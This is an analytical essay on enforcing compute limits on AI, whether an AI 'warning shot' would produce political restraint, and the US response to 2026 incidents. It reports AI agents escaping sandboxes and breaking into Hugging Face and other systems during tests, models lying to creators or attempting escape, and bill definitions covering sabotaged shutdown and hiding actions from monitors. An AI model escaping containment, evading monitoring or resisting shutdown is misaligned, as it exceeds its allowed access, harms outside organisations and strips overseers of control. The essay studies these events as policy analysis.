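US limits on selling AI chips to China are the closest real test of enforcing a compute limit. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security enforces them, along with controls on thousands of other goods. In 2024 the bureau had a budget of about $190 million, fewer than 200 enforcement agents, and about a dozen officers abroad to check where exports had gone. Congress raised its budget to about $235 million for 2026, still roughly the price of 6,000 high-end AI chips at $40,000 each.

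The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because nobody kept the kind of register that a compute limit would require. This is mainly a failure of state capacity. More enforcement agents would help, as would chips that report their location.

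The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, is harder to classify. The company allegedly helped supply restricted chips to China. Lau and colleagues recount a New York Times report that Commerce agents investigated it for months, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case then went to the Justice Department in late 2025. Commerce says it followed proper procedure, and prosecutors do normally take over criminal cases. But Commerce didn't add Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, which restricts exports to them, until 23 November 2026, after a public scandal. The agents had evidently already found the company, so the delay wasn't a failure of detection and, if the newspaper's account is right, probably reflects a lack of will.

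Export licences are a much clearer matter of political will, because better inspectors would not stop sales that the government has made legal. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, after the company lobbied for it. Records released by a House committee chairman in November 2026 show that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May. They included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. None of the chips had shipped as of May, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. If all the approved chips had arrived, they would have amounted to about six times the median estimate for a year of smuggling.

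Chinese developers could also rent restricted chips in data centres abroad without importing any. Commerce issued an interim rule to address this loophole on 16 November. The loophole existed partly because the rules were written to control the hardware and did too little to cover who used it. But Commerce acted without a new law, which suggests it could have acted earlier. A register of chip locations would not have revealed the problem, because the chips were where their owners said they were.

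Export controls are an imperfect test of a compute limit because China's government has had little reason to help enforce them. Under a treaty, it would have agreed to inspections and would want American compliance in return. But export controls only require the United States to restrict sales to a rival, while a compute limit would require it to restrain its own companies too. Officials who approved the sale of hundreds of thousands of chips to China would face much more pressure to make exceptions for American companies.

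### The comparison with nuclear inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. In the mid-2020s it did this with fewer than 300 inspectors and about €150 million a year from its regular budget. It monitors more than 700 declared facilities, according to Scher and colleagues. A compute agency might manage with a staff of similar size if it inspected only very large data centres, but it would need a larger one to visit tens of thousands of small clusters.

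The IAEA's record shows failures of both detection and enforcement. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly at a complex that inspectors regularly visited. The inspectors' powers mostly covered declared material, so in 1997 the agency adopted a model agreement that gave them wider access. In North Korea, samples taken in 1992 indicated that the country had produced more plutonium than it admitted, and the agency reported this to the UN Security Council the next year. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006 anyway, because the major powers had found no penalty or bargain that would stop it.

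Several features of the nuclear system would transfer well to chips. Both technologies depend on a few specialised suppliers and on large, equipment-heavy plants. The IAEA's seals and cameras can't prevent a theft, but they make it hard to hide, and monitoring devices on chips could be designed to meet the same standard. There is also a precedent for inspections in Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips but which few countries recognise as a state. It accepts IAEA inspections through an arrangement with the agency and the United States, although it isn't a party to the main nuclear treaty.

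But uranium is easier to police in other ways. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb, and that amount stays the same, while the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls threefold every year. Enrichment leaves particles that inspectors can collect on a cloth, whereas a chip that has trained an illegal model looks like any other chip. Unlike a stolen bomb, a stolen model can also be copied onto as many computers as can run it.

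Inspectors enforcing a compute limit would have to monitor how AI chips are used as well as count them. In this respect chips are more like centrifuges than uranium, since the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material, depending on how long the operator runs the gas through them. But AI chips have many more civilian users than centrifuges do. Banks, hospitals and shops use them every day and would have reason to complain about inspections that interrupted their service.

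### Would chip control need mass surveillance?

Critics of Plan A have called its chip rules a "global panopticon". *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies that they resemble American rules for controlled drugs such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies that handle these drugs have to register and pass inspections, and pharmacies record each sale in a database. These rules annoy doctors and patients and sometimes contribute to shortages, but they haven't created a police state. The essay argues that chips should be easier to regulate because there are fewer factories, owned by bigger companies.

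Ordinary people would hardly notice such rules at first. Household laptops don't contain chips like the H100, which costs about $40,000. Linking small computers is very inefficient, and Plan A estimates that training one frontier model this way would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers. Plan A guesses that the rules would raise chip prices by a few per cent and move the industry from about the 50th percentile of regulatory burden to the 95th. It also notes that in January 2026 the Trump administration quietly required chipmakers to check their customers' identities and physical security, and few people objected.

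In the drug case, registration gave officials the information they needed, but they still failed to prevent an epidemic of addiction. From 2006 to 2012, drug companies shipped about 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills in the United States, and the Drug Enforcement Administration tracked the shipments in a database. A single hidden cluster might defeat a compute limit, whereas a drug regulator can lose some pills without losing control of the whole problem.

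The essay concedes that Plan A would restrict freedom in three ways. It would regulate the chip industry more heavily and ban the training of new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. And if production of consumer devices approached twice its current level, governments might have to tax them until manufacturers could switch to chips that can't train AI. At current growth rates, production would approach that level in the mid-2030s.

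Restricting research would be more intrusive than tracking hardware. *Plan A by AI 2040* argues that a near-total halt would need "fairly massive and intrusive AI-assisted surveillance", because nobody could draw a clean line between permitted and forbidden research. Scher and colleagues hope to keep the restrictions narrow, but the restrictions must also slow the fall in compute requirements. They warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if that fall continued. They doubt that governments could monitor those computers, and they consider such monitoring morally undesirable even if it were possible.

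## Do the plans need a warning shot, and would one work?

Governments would have to pay for chip inspectors, licensing staff or a national AI project well before they saw any benefit. Many people in AI policy expect governments to do so only after a frightening incident. None of the main plans formally requires a harmful accident, but some would be much harder to adopt without one.

### Which plans wait for an incident?

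Two plans state a trigger, and in both it is mainly a capability surprise. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner expects "the first genuinely terrifying demonstrations of AI" to help bring in the national security agencies. He also thinks the discovery of Chinese spies in the laboratories is "fairly likely to be a major factor in the ultimate trigger". Harris and Harris believe the spies are already there, calling the leading laboratories "almost certainly" penetrated by the Chinese Communist Party. If they are right, infiltration alone has not been enough, and Aschenbrenner's trigger would have to be a public scandal about it.

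The other plan with a stated trigger is Plan A. In Astral Codex Ten's account, several "Mythos moments", named after the Anthropic model, convince the American government. The AI Futures Project's announcement mentions only "decisive action on the part of the US and Chinese governments". Axios' *First look* (2026) reported the plan's release on 9 July, a few days before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the AI Futures Project did not choose the trigger to fit that incident. Kokotajlo has since said that more incidents of that kind might change minds in Beijing. Plan A therefore relies on a capability surprise to move Washington, and perhaps on warning shots to move China.

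Other plans rely on persuasion. *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*, from the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, says "the major impediment to people recognizing the threat is getting them to understand it". It collects statements by American politicians of both parties as evidence of progress. One of them called superintelligence "one of the largest existential threats that we face right now". By Brinkerhoff's test, speeches like these are weak evidence of political will. *A Narrow Path* also relies on persuasion, since it asks legislators to act immediately.

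The MIRI draft agreement is officially a persuasion plan, because it is meant for a time when leaders "are mobilized". But under it the United States would give up its lead in AI, so it becomes plausible only if something very alarming happens. The same is probably true of the Sanders–Casar bill, which would pause advanced development until a new regulator was ready. The FRONTIER Act depends much less on an incident, since it mostly calls for reports and audits from companies. Hastings-Woodhouse "analyzes a scenario" in which the American government has already taken control, so her proposal doesn't depend on any particular trigger.

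### Would a clear incident come first?

The argument for relying on a warning shot has five premises:

1. A serious AI incident happens before an irreversible catastrophe.
2. People notice the incident and attribute it to AI.
3. They understand it as loss of control and not as misuse.
4. Governments respond with restraint.
5. They do so in time.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt the first premise for the most useful kind of warning shot, a failed attempt by an AI capable of killing everyone. They write on the If Anyone Builds It website that "Superintelligences don't give warning shots", because such an AI would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop. They expect any earlier disaster to come from a much weaker system. They also expect no steady increase in damage to alert people, since an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet.

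*Preparing for a warning shot* replies that this picture fits modern AI less well than it once seemed to, because developers keep changing their models, the models' abilities are uneven, and progress towards superintelligence may be slow. A model that expected its developer to replace it soon might try to escape before it was good enough to succeed. OpenAI's agents have now broken out of a test and attacked another company, so the first premise looks fairly strong if a break-in counts as serious, but weaker if only mass deaths would make a government act.

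Whether the second premise holds depends on the kind of incident. Scientists still disagree about where Covid came from, and a virus designed with AI might look natural. The best evidence could be a record of conversations with a chatbot, but the AI company might have deleted it or be reluctant to publish it, and a careful attacker would have spread the work over several accounts and models. Cyberattacks are easier to attribute to AI, because AI agents work faster than people can and the AI company may find the attack in its logs.

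Even then, people have to feel the effects. In 2015 hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but the attack made little lasting impression outside the security world. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, never reached the pipeline's controls, but the company shut the pipeline as a precaution and the White House got involved. The petrol queues that followed the shutdown mattered more politically than the sophistication of the attack.

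People also have to recognize an incident as a warning. A comment on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* quotes the essayist Gwern on Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened users in 2023. Gwern argued that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation", because people can disagree about whether an incident is a warning or a minor bug. This is a serious problem when nobody is hurt. But agreement is still possible. Officials often agree about what near misses mean in fields such as aviation, where investigators have authority and a shared method.

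The third premise fails if companies can explain the incident as misuse. In the bioweapon example from If Anyone Builds It, they do this by blaming the terrorist. Yudkowsky and Soares add that if the terrorist had to trick the model into helping, companies could say the model was too stupid to notice and that the remedy is a more intelligent model.

Yet Yudkowsky and Soares also give the best reply. The United States invaded Iraq after the attacks of September 2001, though Iraq had little to do with them, because some officials already wanted to remove its government. Politicians who wanted to ban superintelligence could similarly use a disaster caused by a much weaker AI. A plan for licensing hardly needs the third premise, since the misuse of a model is a good reason to test models before release, but a plan to halt superintelligence needs it much more.

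Different incidents would run into trouble at different points:

| Incident | Would people notice? | Would they blame AI? | Likely demand afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic caused with AI's help | Yes | Perhaps not, as proof is difficult | Vaccines, controls on synthetic DNA, more AI for medicine |
| AI weapons that win a battle | Partly, as much would be secret | Yes | More AI weapons |
| AI cyberattack on power or water | Yes, if services fail | Probably | Better defences, many of them using AI |
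| AI caught trying to escape | Only if the developer discloses it | Yes | Retraining, new safeguards or a pause |

An attempted escape is the clearest evidence of loss of control, but it is also the easiest to keep secret and the least frightening to people who don't follow AI.

### Would governments hold back?

The best-known argument against the fourth premise draws on the response to Covid. In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2022) compared AI with gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. A few researchers do this work, often with public money, and it earns almost nothing. He argued that if governments could not agree to ban it after a pandemic that killed millions of people, they would not restrain a hugely profitable industry after an AI incident.

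Kokotajlo replied in the comments that Covid is only one example, and that governments can fail at an easy task while succeeding at a harder one. Other readers mentioned the slow spread of nuclear weapons, the destruction of most chemical weapons and the ban on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. But one reader cited the researcher Anders Sandberg's conclusion that things are easy to ban when nobody really wants them. Chemical weapons had limited military value against a prepared enemy, and manufacturers could replace the ozone-damaging chemicals. Companies and armies want advanced AI very much, so the most relevant of these examples is nuclear weapons, which the great powers kept.

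The Covid example has also become slightly less bleak. In May 2025, more than five years after the pandemic began, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. This was far from a worldwide ban, but it shows that an incident can contribute to restraint long after people have dismissed its effect.

Some safety researchers hoped that warning shots would influence developers more than governments. In the discussion of Soares's post, Evan Hubinger said he had always had in mind big laboratories that already worried about AI risk. Rohin Shah expected an incident to make the danger clearer, which would lead to more safety research and make it easier to get companies to adopt particular safety methods. A company's managers can act faster than a legislature. But an executive who catches a model trying to escape knows that a rival may carry on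 if the company stops, and the executive may also doubt that one attempt proves much about the next model.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers would also find it hard to learn the right lesson from a warning shot. After the Apollo 1 fire killed three astronauts in 1967, NASA's engineers traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant pipe, in a cabin full of pure oxygen. They understood every part of the spacecraft and could redesign it. An AI company that sees unexpected behaviour usually retrains the model until the behaviour is rare, without knowing exactly what produced it. Developers could still stop, but they would have trouble showing when it was safe to start again.

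Getting several governments to restrain themselves is even harder. As Friedman puts it, "common danger does not resolve disagreements over relative power". An incident at an American company might convince the US government that it needs better security and the Chinese government that it needs a better AI.

The fifth premise, about timing, also conflicts with some of the others. A frightening incident probably requires a capable AI, and a capable AI leaves less time to respond. Rodriguez and Cox place the president's decision on Plan A in 2028 or 2029, so an incident that moved Congress only in 2030 would come too late. A severe disaster, such as a pandemic, could also take up all the attention that officials might have given to AI, while AI companies continued training.

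The reply is that a shock can change policy quickly if somebody has prepared. *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) points out that the attacks of September 2001 reversed George W. Bush's plan to reduce America's commitments abroad. Russia's invasion of Ukraine similarly upset President Biden's hope of stable relations with Moscow. Policymakers could have foreseen many of the trends behind these events. A comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement also argues for having a plan ready in case political will appears suddenly.

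### What happens after other disasters

Political scientists have studied this question in other fields for decades. John Kingdon based *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) on 247 interviews with people who worked on American health and transport policy. He described three largely separate streams: problems that officials are worried about, proposals that specialists have worked out, and political conditions such as the national mood and election results. A policy window is a chance for advocates to join the three, and it usually closes soon. Kingdon found that a disaster seldom put an issue on the agenda by itself. It had more effect when it confirmed an existing worry or followed similar events.

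Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) defines a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm. It also affects a particular place or group, and officials and the public learn of it at about the same time. A power cut caused by AI could meet this definition. An AI's escape attempt that its developer disclosed weeks later would fit it poorly, because the company would have had time to prepare an explanation.

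Birkland found that similar events could have very different effects depending on who was ready to use them. American earthquake scientists and engineers had formed a community that pressed for research and safer buildings after each earthquake. There was no comparable group for hurricanes in the period he studied, so Congress talked mostly about relief for victims. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 helped end a long deadlock over who should pay for spills, and the next year Congress passed a law using proposals it had already debated.

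Nuclear power may be the closest match for AI. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, opponents said it proved reactors were dangerous. Supporters replied that the containment building had worked and very little radiation had escaped. Both sides were well organised, and they argued about what the accident meant as well as how to respond. AI safety groups and AI companies would probably have a similar argument about an AI accident.

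Arjen Boin, Paul 't Hart and Allan McConnell studied such contests in a 2009 paper on "crisis exploitation", which drew on 15 cases. They distinguished three ways to frame a crisis. People can play it down as an unfortunate incident, treat it as a threat to arrangements that deserve protection, or use it to expose what is wrong with those arrangements. After an AI break-in, a developer might choose the first. A security official who feared losing to China might choose the second and ask for more money for American AI, while a campaigner for a halt might choose the third. The incident would give all three a bigger audience, so an advocate of restraint can't assume that more attention will help.

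Large studies suggest that disasters don't reliably lead to the laws one might expect. Daniel Nohrstedt and colleagues (2021) compared natural disasters with policies for reducing disaster risk in 85 countries over eight years. Countries with more frequent or more severe disasters did not generally improve their policies more than others. Governments may find an AI incident harder to ignore than a natural disaster, because they can blame a company for it. The study is therefore better evidence that harm alone has a weak effect on policy than it is evidence about the effect of accidents in a regulated industry.

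Disasters can also lead lawmakers to loosen rules, as research on American mass shootings shows. Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin (2020) found that a mass shooting led to about 15 per cent more gun bills in the state's legislature over the following year. Where Republicans controlled the legislature, the number of new laws loosening gun restrictions rose by about 75 per cent. They found no significant effect on the laws passed by Democratic legislatures. Lawmakers in both parties cared about the shootings but favoured opposite remedies. This precedent gives little reason to expect an AI disaster to settle whether to slow down or race.

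### Putting numbers on the chain

None of this research gives a probability for AI, but a simple calculation shows how quickly doubts accumulate. Suppose each of the five premises has a 70 per cent chance of being true, provided that the earlier ones are. The chance that all five are true is 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent. Small changes in the assumption have a large effect:

| Chance of each step | Chance of all five |
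|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 60% | 8% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 59% |

Two forecasters made similar calculations in the comments on So8res's post, and both later worked with Kokotajlo on AI scenarios. Eli Lifland gave a 75 per cent chance that at least one warning shot would happen, 50 per cent that people worried about AI would have a good plan for it, and 35 per cent that they would have the influence to carry it out. These multiply to about 13 per cent. He then gave the plan a 5 per cent chance of making the difference between a catastrophe and a good future, which reduced the total to 0.66 per cent. His final figure is low mostly because of the difficulty of making AI safe, which better politics might not solve.

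Thomas Larsen put the chance of a warning shot below 10 per cent. If one happened, he gave an 80 per cent chance that society would put more resources into safety and hold back on capabilities, and a 70 per cent chance that this would be enough. Together, these estimates put the chance of a warning shot that works below 5.6 per cent. He was counting mainly on AI researchers to change their behaviour, and largely agreed with Soares about governments. Both men described their estimates as quick and rough, and anyone who regards the Hugging Face attack as a warning shot would now think Larsen's first estimate much too low.

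The steps may also be correlated. If so, multiplying separate estimates can give the wrong answer, unless each estimate assumes that the earlier steps have happened. For example, a dramatic incident that people clearly blame on AI may be more likely to produce restraint. If all five steps succeed or fail together, the overall chance of success is 70 per cent. But success at one step can make another less likely, as when only a very capable AI can cause enough alarm and by then there is too little time. Five separate estimates of 70 per cent are therefore compatible with any overall chance between zero and 70 per cent.

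More than one incident would help. If three incidents each had an independent 17 per cent chance of leading to timely restraint, the chance that at least one did so would be about 42 per cent. With ten, it would be about 84 per cent. But the incidents would not be independent, because they would involve many of the same politicians and companies. Suppose there is a one in three chance that the political system is receptive. If it is, each incident has a 51 per cent chance of success, and if it isn't, none can succeed. The average for a single incident is still 17 per cent, but three incidents give only 29 per cent, and no number of incidents can give more than 33 per cent. People who expect repeated shocks to work eventually are assuming that each failure is bad luck, but the political system may be unreceptive to all of them.

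Political will could also come from other sources, such as anger about jobs, an election, a capability surprise or patient persuasion. If these together had a 20 per cent chance of success, independent of whether a single incident worked, the total chance would rise from 17 to about 33 per cent. Some campaigners think the chance is much higher than 20 per cent, because an AI disaster could kill the politicians themselves. They argue that leaders took nuclear weapons seriously before anyone had exploded one, so leaders should be able to understand AI without a disaster. This is a good answer to the claim that governments respond only to deaths, although those leaders responded by trying to build nuclear weapons.

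### When small incidents stop being news

Repeated incidents can also make people less worried. Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *If Anyone Builds It* that people once expected the world to take notice if an AI lied to its creators or tried to escape. When models did these things in laboratory tests, most people were unconcerned. Yudkowsky and Soares expect slightly more serious attempts to be "an old story" by the time one succeeds.

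Research on tornado warnings gives this fear some support. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) found that false alarms in the United States appeared to make people less careful. They estimated that tornadoes kill 12 to 29 per cent more people where the false-alarm rate is one standard deviation higher. People who have heard repeated warnings about AI and seen no disaster may treat an incident that does little damage as a false alarm, even though it isn't exactly one.

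Experts can become used to danger too. From 1981, engineers working on the American space shuttle repeatedly found that hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in its booster rockets. The shuttles kept returning safely, and managers came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. In January 1986 a seal failed on a cold morning, destroying *Challenger* and killing its crew of seven. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the "normalization of deviance". An AI company could become used to escape attempts in the same way, especially if each one ended with a successful patch.

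Suppose each incident that fails to produce restraint reduces the next one's chance of producing it by a third. Three incidents would then give about a 32 per cent chance of restraint instead of 42 per cent, and even an endless series would give only about 41 per cent. But Kingdon thought that similar events could reinforce each other, and the second 737 MAX crash led to a grounding when the first had not. The second crash was as bad as the first, though, and it suggested a common cause. A long series of minor AI failures with different causes would be easier to dismiss.

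How people describe a near miss also matters. Catherine Tinsley, Robin Dillon and Matthew Cronin (2012) found that people took fewer precautions after a near miss that looked like evidence of resilience, and more after one that showed how easily things could have gone wrong. A company that reports a model's escape as "contained" encourages people to see it as evidence of resilience. A report that explained which safeguards had failed, and what the model could have done next, would encourage people to see how easily it could have caused harm, even if no one had been hurt.

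### Is it wrong to hope for one?

Some people conclude that they should hope for a small disaster if it could prevent an enormous one, and the arithmetic can look overwhelmingly in favour. For example, an incident might kill 10,000 people but have a 17 per cent chance of producing timely restraint that lowers the risk of human extinction by one percentage point. With eight billion people alive, the expected saving is about 13.6 million lives.

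But the calculation assumes that the incident can only help. If it also has a 20 per cent chance of starting a race that raises the risk of extinction by one percentage point, the expected result is a loss of 2.4 million lives, in addition to the 10,000. Nobody knows whether the incident would be more likely to help or to start such a race, and the evidence from mass shootings and Sputnik gives little reason to be confident. It would certainly kill the first 10,000 people, for a benefit that depends on a prediction about politicians.

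Hoping for a warning shot also raises a moral objection, which better predictions would not remove. The victims would not have agreed to die so that everyone else could learn a political lesson. Hoping for their deaths is less serious than causing them, but it could affect what people do. A safety researcher who thought minor disasters were useful might work less hard to prevent one, or delay telling a company about a flaw. Even the suspicion of this could ruin the credibility of people who warn about AI, because the public would reasonably ask whether they wanted a disaster to prove them right.

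People can think about warning shots and still avoid this problem. They can believe an incident is likely, and prefer that it be small and early, without wanting it to happen, just as a fire inspector can keep a draft building code ready for the next fire without hoping for one. Yudkowsky and Soares favour this kind of preparation but advise against "praying for a minor catastrophe that wakes people up". They want governments to act on existing evidence, which would not require anyone else to be harmed.

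## What did governments do after the AI incidents of 2026?

After the AI incidents of summer 2026, members of the US Congress proposed several new controls on AI and demanded answers from OpenAI. The White House obtained voluntary promises from six companies. By early December, Congress had not enacted any law on the safety of AI models.

### What happened

In July OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It ran GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model as agents, which take actions on a computer by themselves. The agents were in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them from real systems, but they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, without anyone telling them to attack it. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part.

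Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it. OpenAI took about a week to learn that its model was responsible, and disclosed the breach on 21 July. The damage was limited. According to Fox News' *AI kill switch bill could shut down rogue models*, Hugging Face reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and service credentials, but no evidence of changes to its public models.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had left their test environments three times and got into other organisations' systems. Meta and Google later disclosed incidents of their own.

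These events satisfy the first two premises of the argument for relying on a warning shot. Something serious happened before any irreversible catastrophe, and people blamed AI for it. The rest of the argument depends on how officials interpreted the incidents and what they did next.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. They could move so quickly because they already had a draft. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) carries a drafting stamp of 13 July, eight days before the disclosure. Lieu also cited Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which had alarmed officials in June. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) shows that a Republican had introduced that separate bill on 25 June. The breach therefore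 brought a much larger audience to proposals that already existed, as Kingdon's account of policy windows would predict.

The Kill Switch Act would apply to a system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The company would also have to offer the system to outside users and earn at least $500 million a year from it. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that such a company would have to be able to shut the system down, block users, disable particular abilities or reduce its computing power. The government would not get a switch of its own. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to act after a "covered incident", such as one in which an AI system:

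- sabotages an instruction to shut down
- hides its abilities or actions from monitoring systems
- pursues a goal its developer never intended
- gains unauthorised access to its own weights
- causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage through unintended conduct.

The order would have to be proportionate to the danger, so officials might limit access to a model before they shut it down. The company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and could later go to court, but it would have to obey in the meantime. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day. At that rate, a company that earned only the minimum $500 million from its model would lose a year's revenue in 25 days.

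Yet the bill would probably not have applied to the breach that made it famous. It excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*, and the attack on Hugging Face began in a test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill also covers only systems offered to third parties, and that OpenAI had not released one of the models involved.

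One sensible reason to exclude tests is that testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour, and a company might test less if every time they succeeded could lead to an emergency order. But a test that reaches another company's servers affects people outside the test. Lawmakers could fix this by exempting tests only while their effects stay inside the test environment.

The reporting rule is also weak. A company would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. OpenAI took about a week to realise what its agents had done, so under this rule it could have waited until around three weeks after the incident to tell the government. It published a report much sooner than that.

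Critics thought the bill went too far. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that officials could use a shutdown power quickly enough to stop an intrusion. He also expects companies to do what the law requires and then stop competing on safety. His objection about speed is strong for an attack that lasts hours, but weaker for a model that has been misbehaving for a week or one that its developer wants to keep running.

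### From the breach to the Senate talks

The executive branch used its strongest powers before OpenAI's models broke into another company. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it suspended the models for everyone until Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June. Officials had acted on what the models could do, so this was a response to a capability surprise. The first reported response to the OpenAI breach was much milder. Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026) cites a Reuters report that President Trump's top technology adviser was monitoring the situation.

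On 31 July dozens of public interest groups, progressive organisations and academics asked Congress for an inquiry, according to FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack*. Lori Trahan, the Democratic co-author of the FRONTIER Act, said, "We can't run AI safety on the honor system" and called for hearings once Congress returned from its summer break.

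Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation on 10 September, seven weeks after the disclosure. He acted as head of a subcommittee that deals with disaster management, and asked OpenAI for details of the breach. The same day, Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess its models. OpenAI replied that it had already investigated and published a detailed report.

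ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) suggests that lawmakers were also reacting to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic that week and accused AI companies of putting competition before safety. It is hard to say how much of September's activity was due to the breach and how much to Coxon.

For a few days, an AI safety law seemed possible. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce a bill as early as the following week. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, was negotiating it with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

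In a letter dated 15 September, seven Democrats and three Republicans in the House asked House leaders for immediate legislation on AI oversight, security and transparency. They warned that "The Congress may not receive another warning shot," according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. Speaker Mike Johnson then cancelled a day of votes, and the House left early for a recess that lasted until after the November elections. President Trump had called fears about AI a "hoax" the day before the letter.

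Senators tried other routes. John Kennedy, a Republican, planned to ask the Senate on 16 September to pass a bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. His bill would require a kill switch controlled by the company instead of the government. He said a wider AI bill "would be impossible" before the elections (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress' AI safety window is closing*). Opponents blocked a separate bill to create an AI Safety Board. A week later, Sanders and Casar introduced their ban on superintelligence, which went to committees in both chambers.

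By 29 September the talks between Cruz and Klobuchar had stalled, ending 19 days of momentum. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the committee would not act before the election. Cruz said that he was frustrated and that the parties had not agreed on a text.

On the same day, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the government cannot enforce it in court. Companies could cite it when lawmakers asked for a statute. It may also help those lawmakers, since a company that has publicly accepted an outside auditor will find it harder to argue that auditing is impossible.

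### The position in early December

The Democrats' victory in the midterm elections put some of the lawmakers most active on AI into stronger positions. House Democrats elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post on 18 November. He wants the current Congress to pass the Kill Switch Act before its term ends on 3 January. As of late November the bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee.

On 19 November Moran and the Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer launched the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, an informal group of members who work together on one subject. The announcement from Whitesides' office, *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026), cites the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents as reasons for creating the caucus. It will endorse bills, help members' offices find experts, and bring in developers and officials to brief Congress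 when something goes wrong.

*Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) points out that seven of the caucus's 26 founding members are Republicans, even though the White House opposes regulation. Including its three chairs, the caucus has 29 members, eight of them Republicans. They range from Casar, who wants to ban superintelligence, to Jay Obernolte, whose FRONTIER Act relies on audits. This range of views makes the caucus a good place to share information, but its members may struggle to agree on a strong bill. A caucus also has no power to summon witnesses or send legislation to a vote.

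Lau and colleagues report that Trahan's rewritten FRONTIER Act would require more incident reporting. It would also add disclosure and audit rules for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. These changes would make the bill address worries about loss of control more directly, but Trahan may have to proceed without Obernolte.

The annual defence bill was the best chance of passing AI legislation before the end of the year, because Congress treats the bill as essential. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* describes a programme in the House version for reporting and fixing AI incidents, limited to the Defense Department. The House passed that version on 22 July, the day after OpenAI's disclosure, so the programme cannot have been a considered response to the breach.

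By December the argument over the defence bill was mostly about selling chips to China. *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, an opinion column in The Business Times, attributes the change to a scandal at Nvidia, whose chief executive conceded under oath on 1 December that some of its chips had been diverted to China. Leaders of both parties supported tighter limits, and lawmakers had a foreign rival to blame and several bills ready, but they still had not passed anything.

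The government did put two binding measures on AI into force. One was the Commerce Department's rule on Chinese companies' use of American chips in foreign data centres, which took effect on 19 November. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the rule also formally cancelled a set of Biden-era controls that the government had already said it would not enforce, including controls on exporting the weights of advanced models. The department thus gave up a legal tool for controlling models while tightening its controls on chips.

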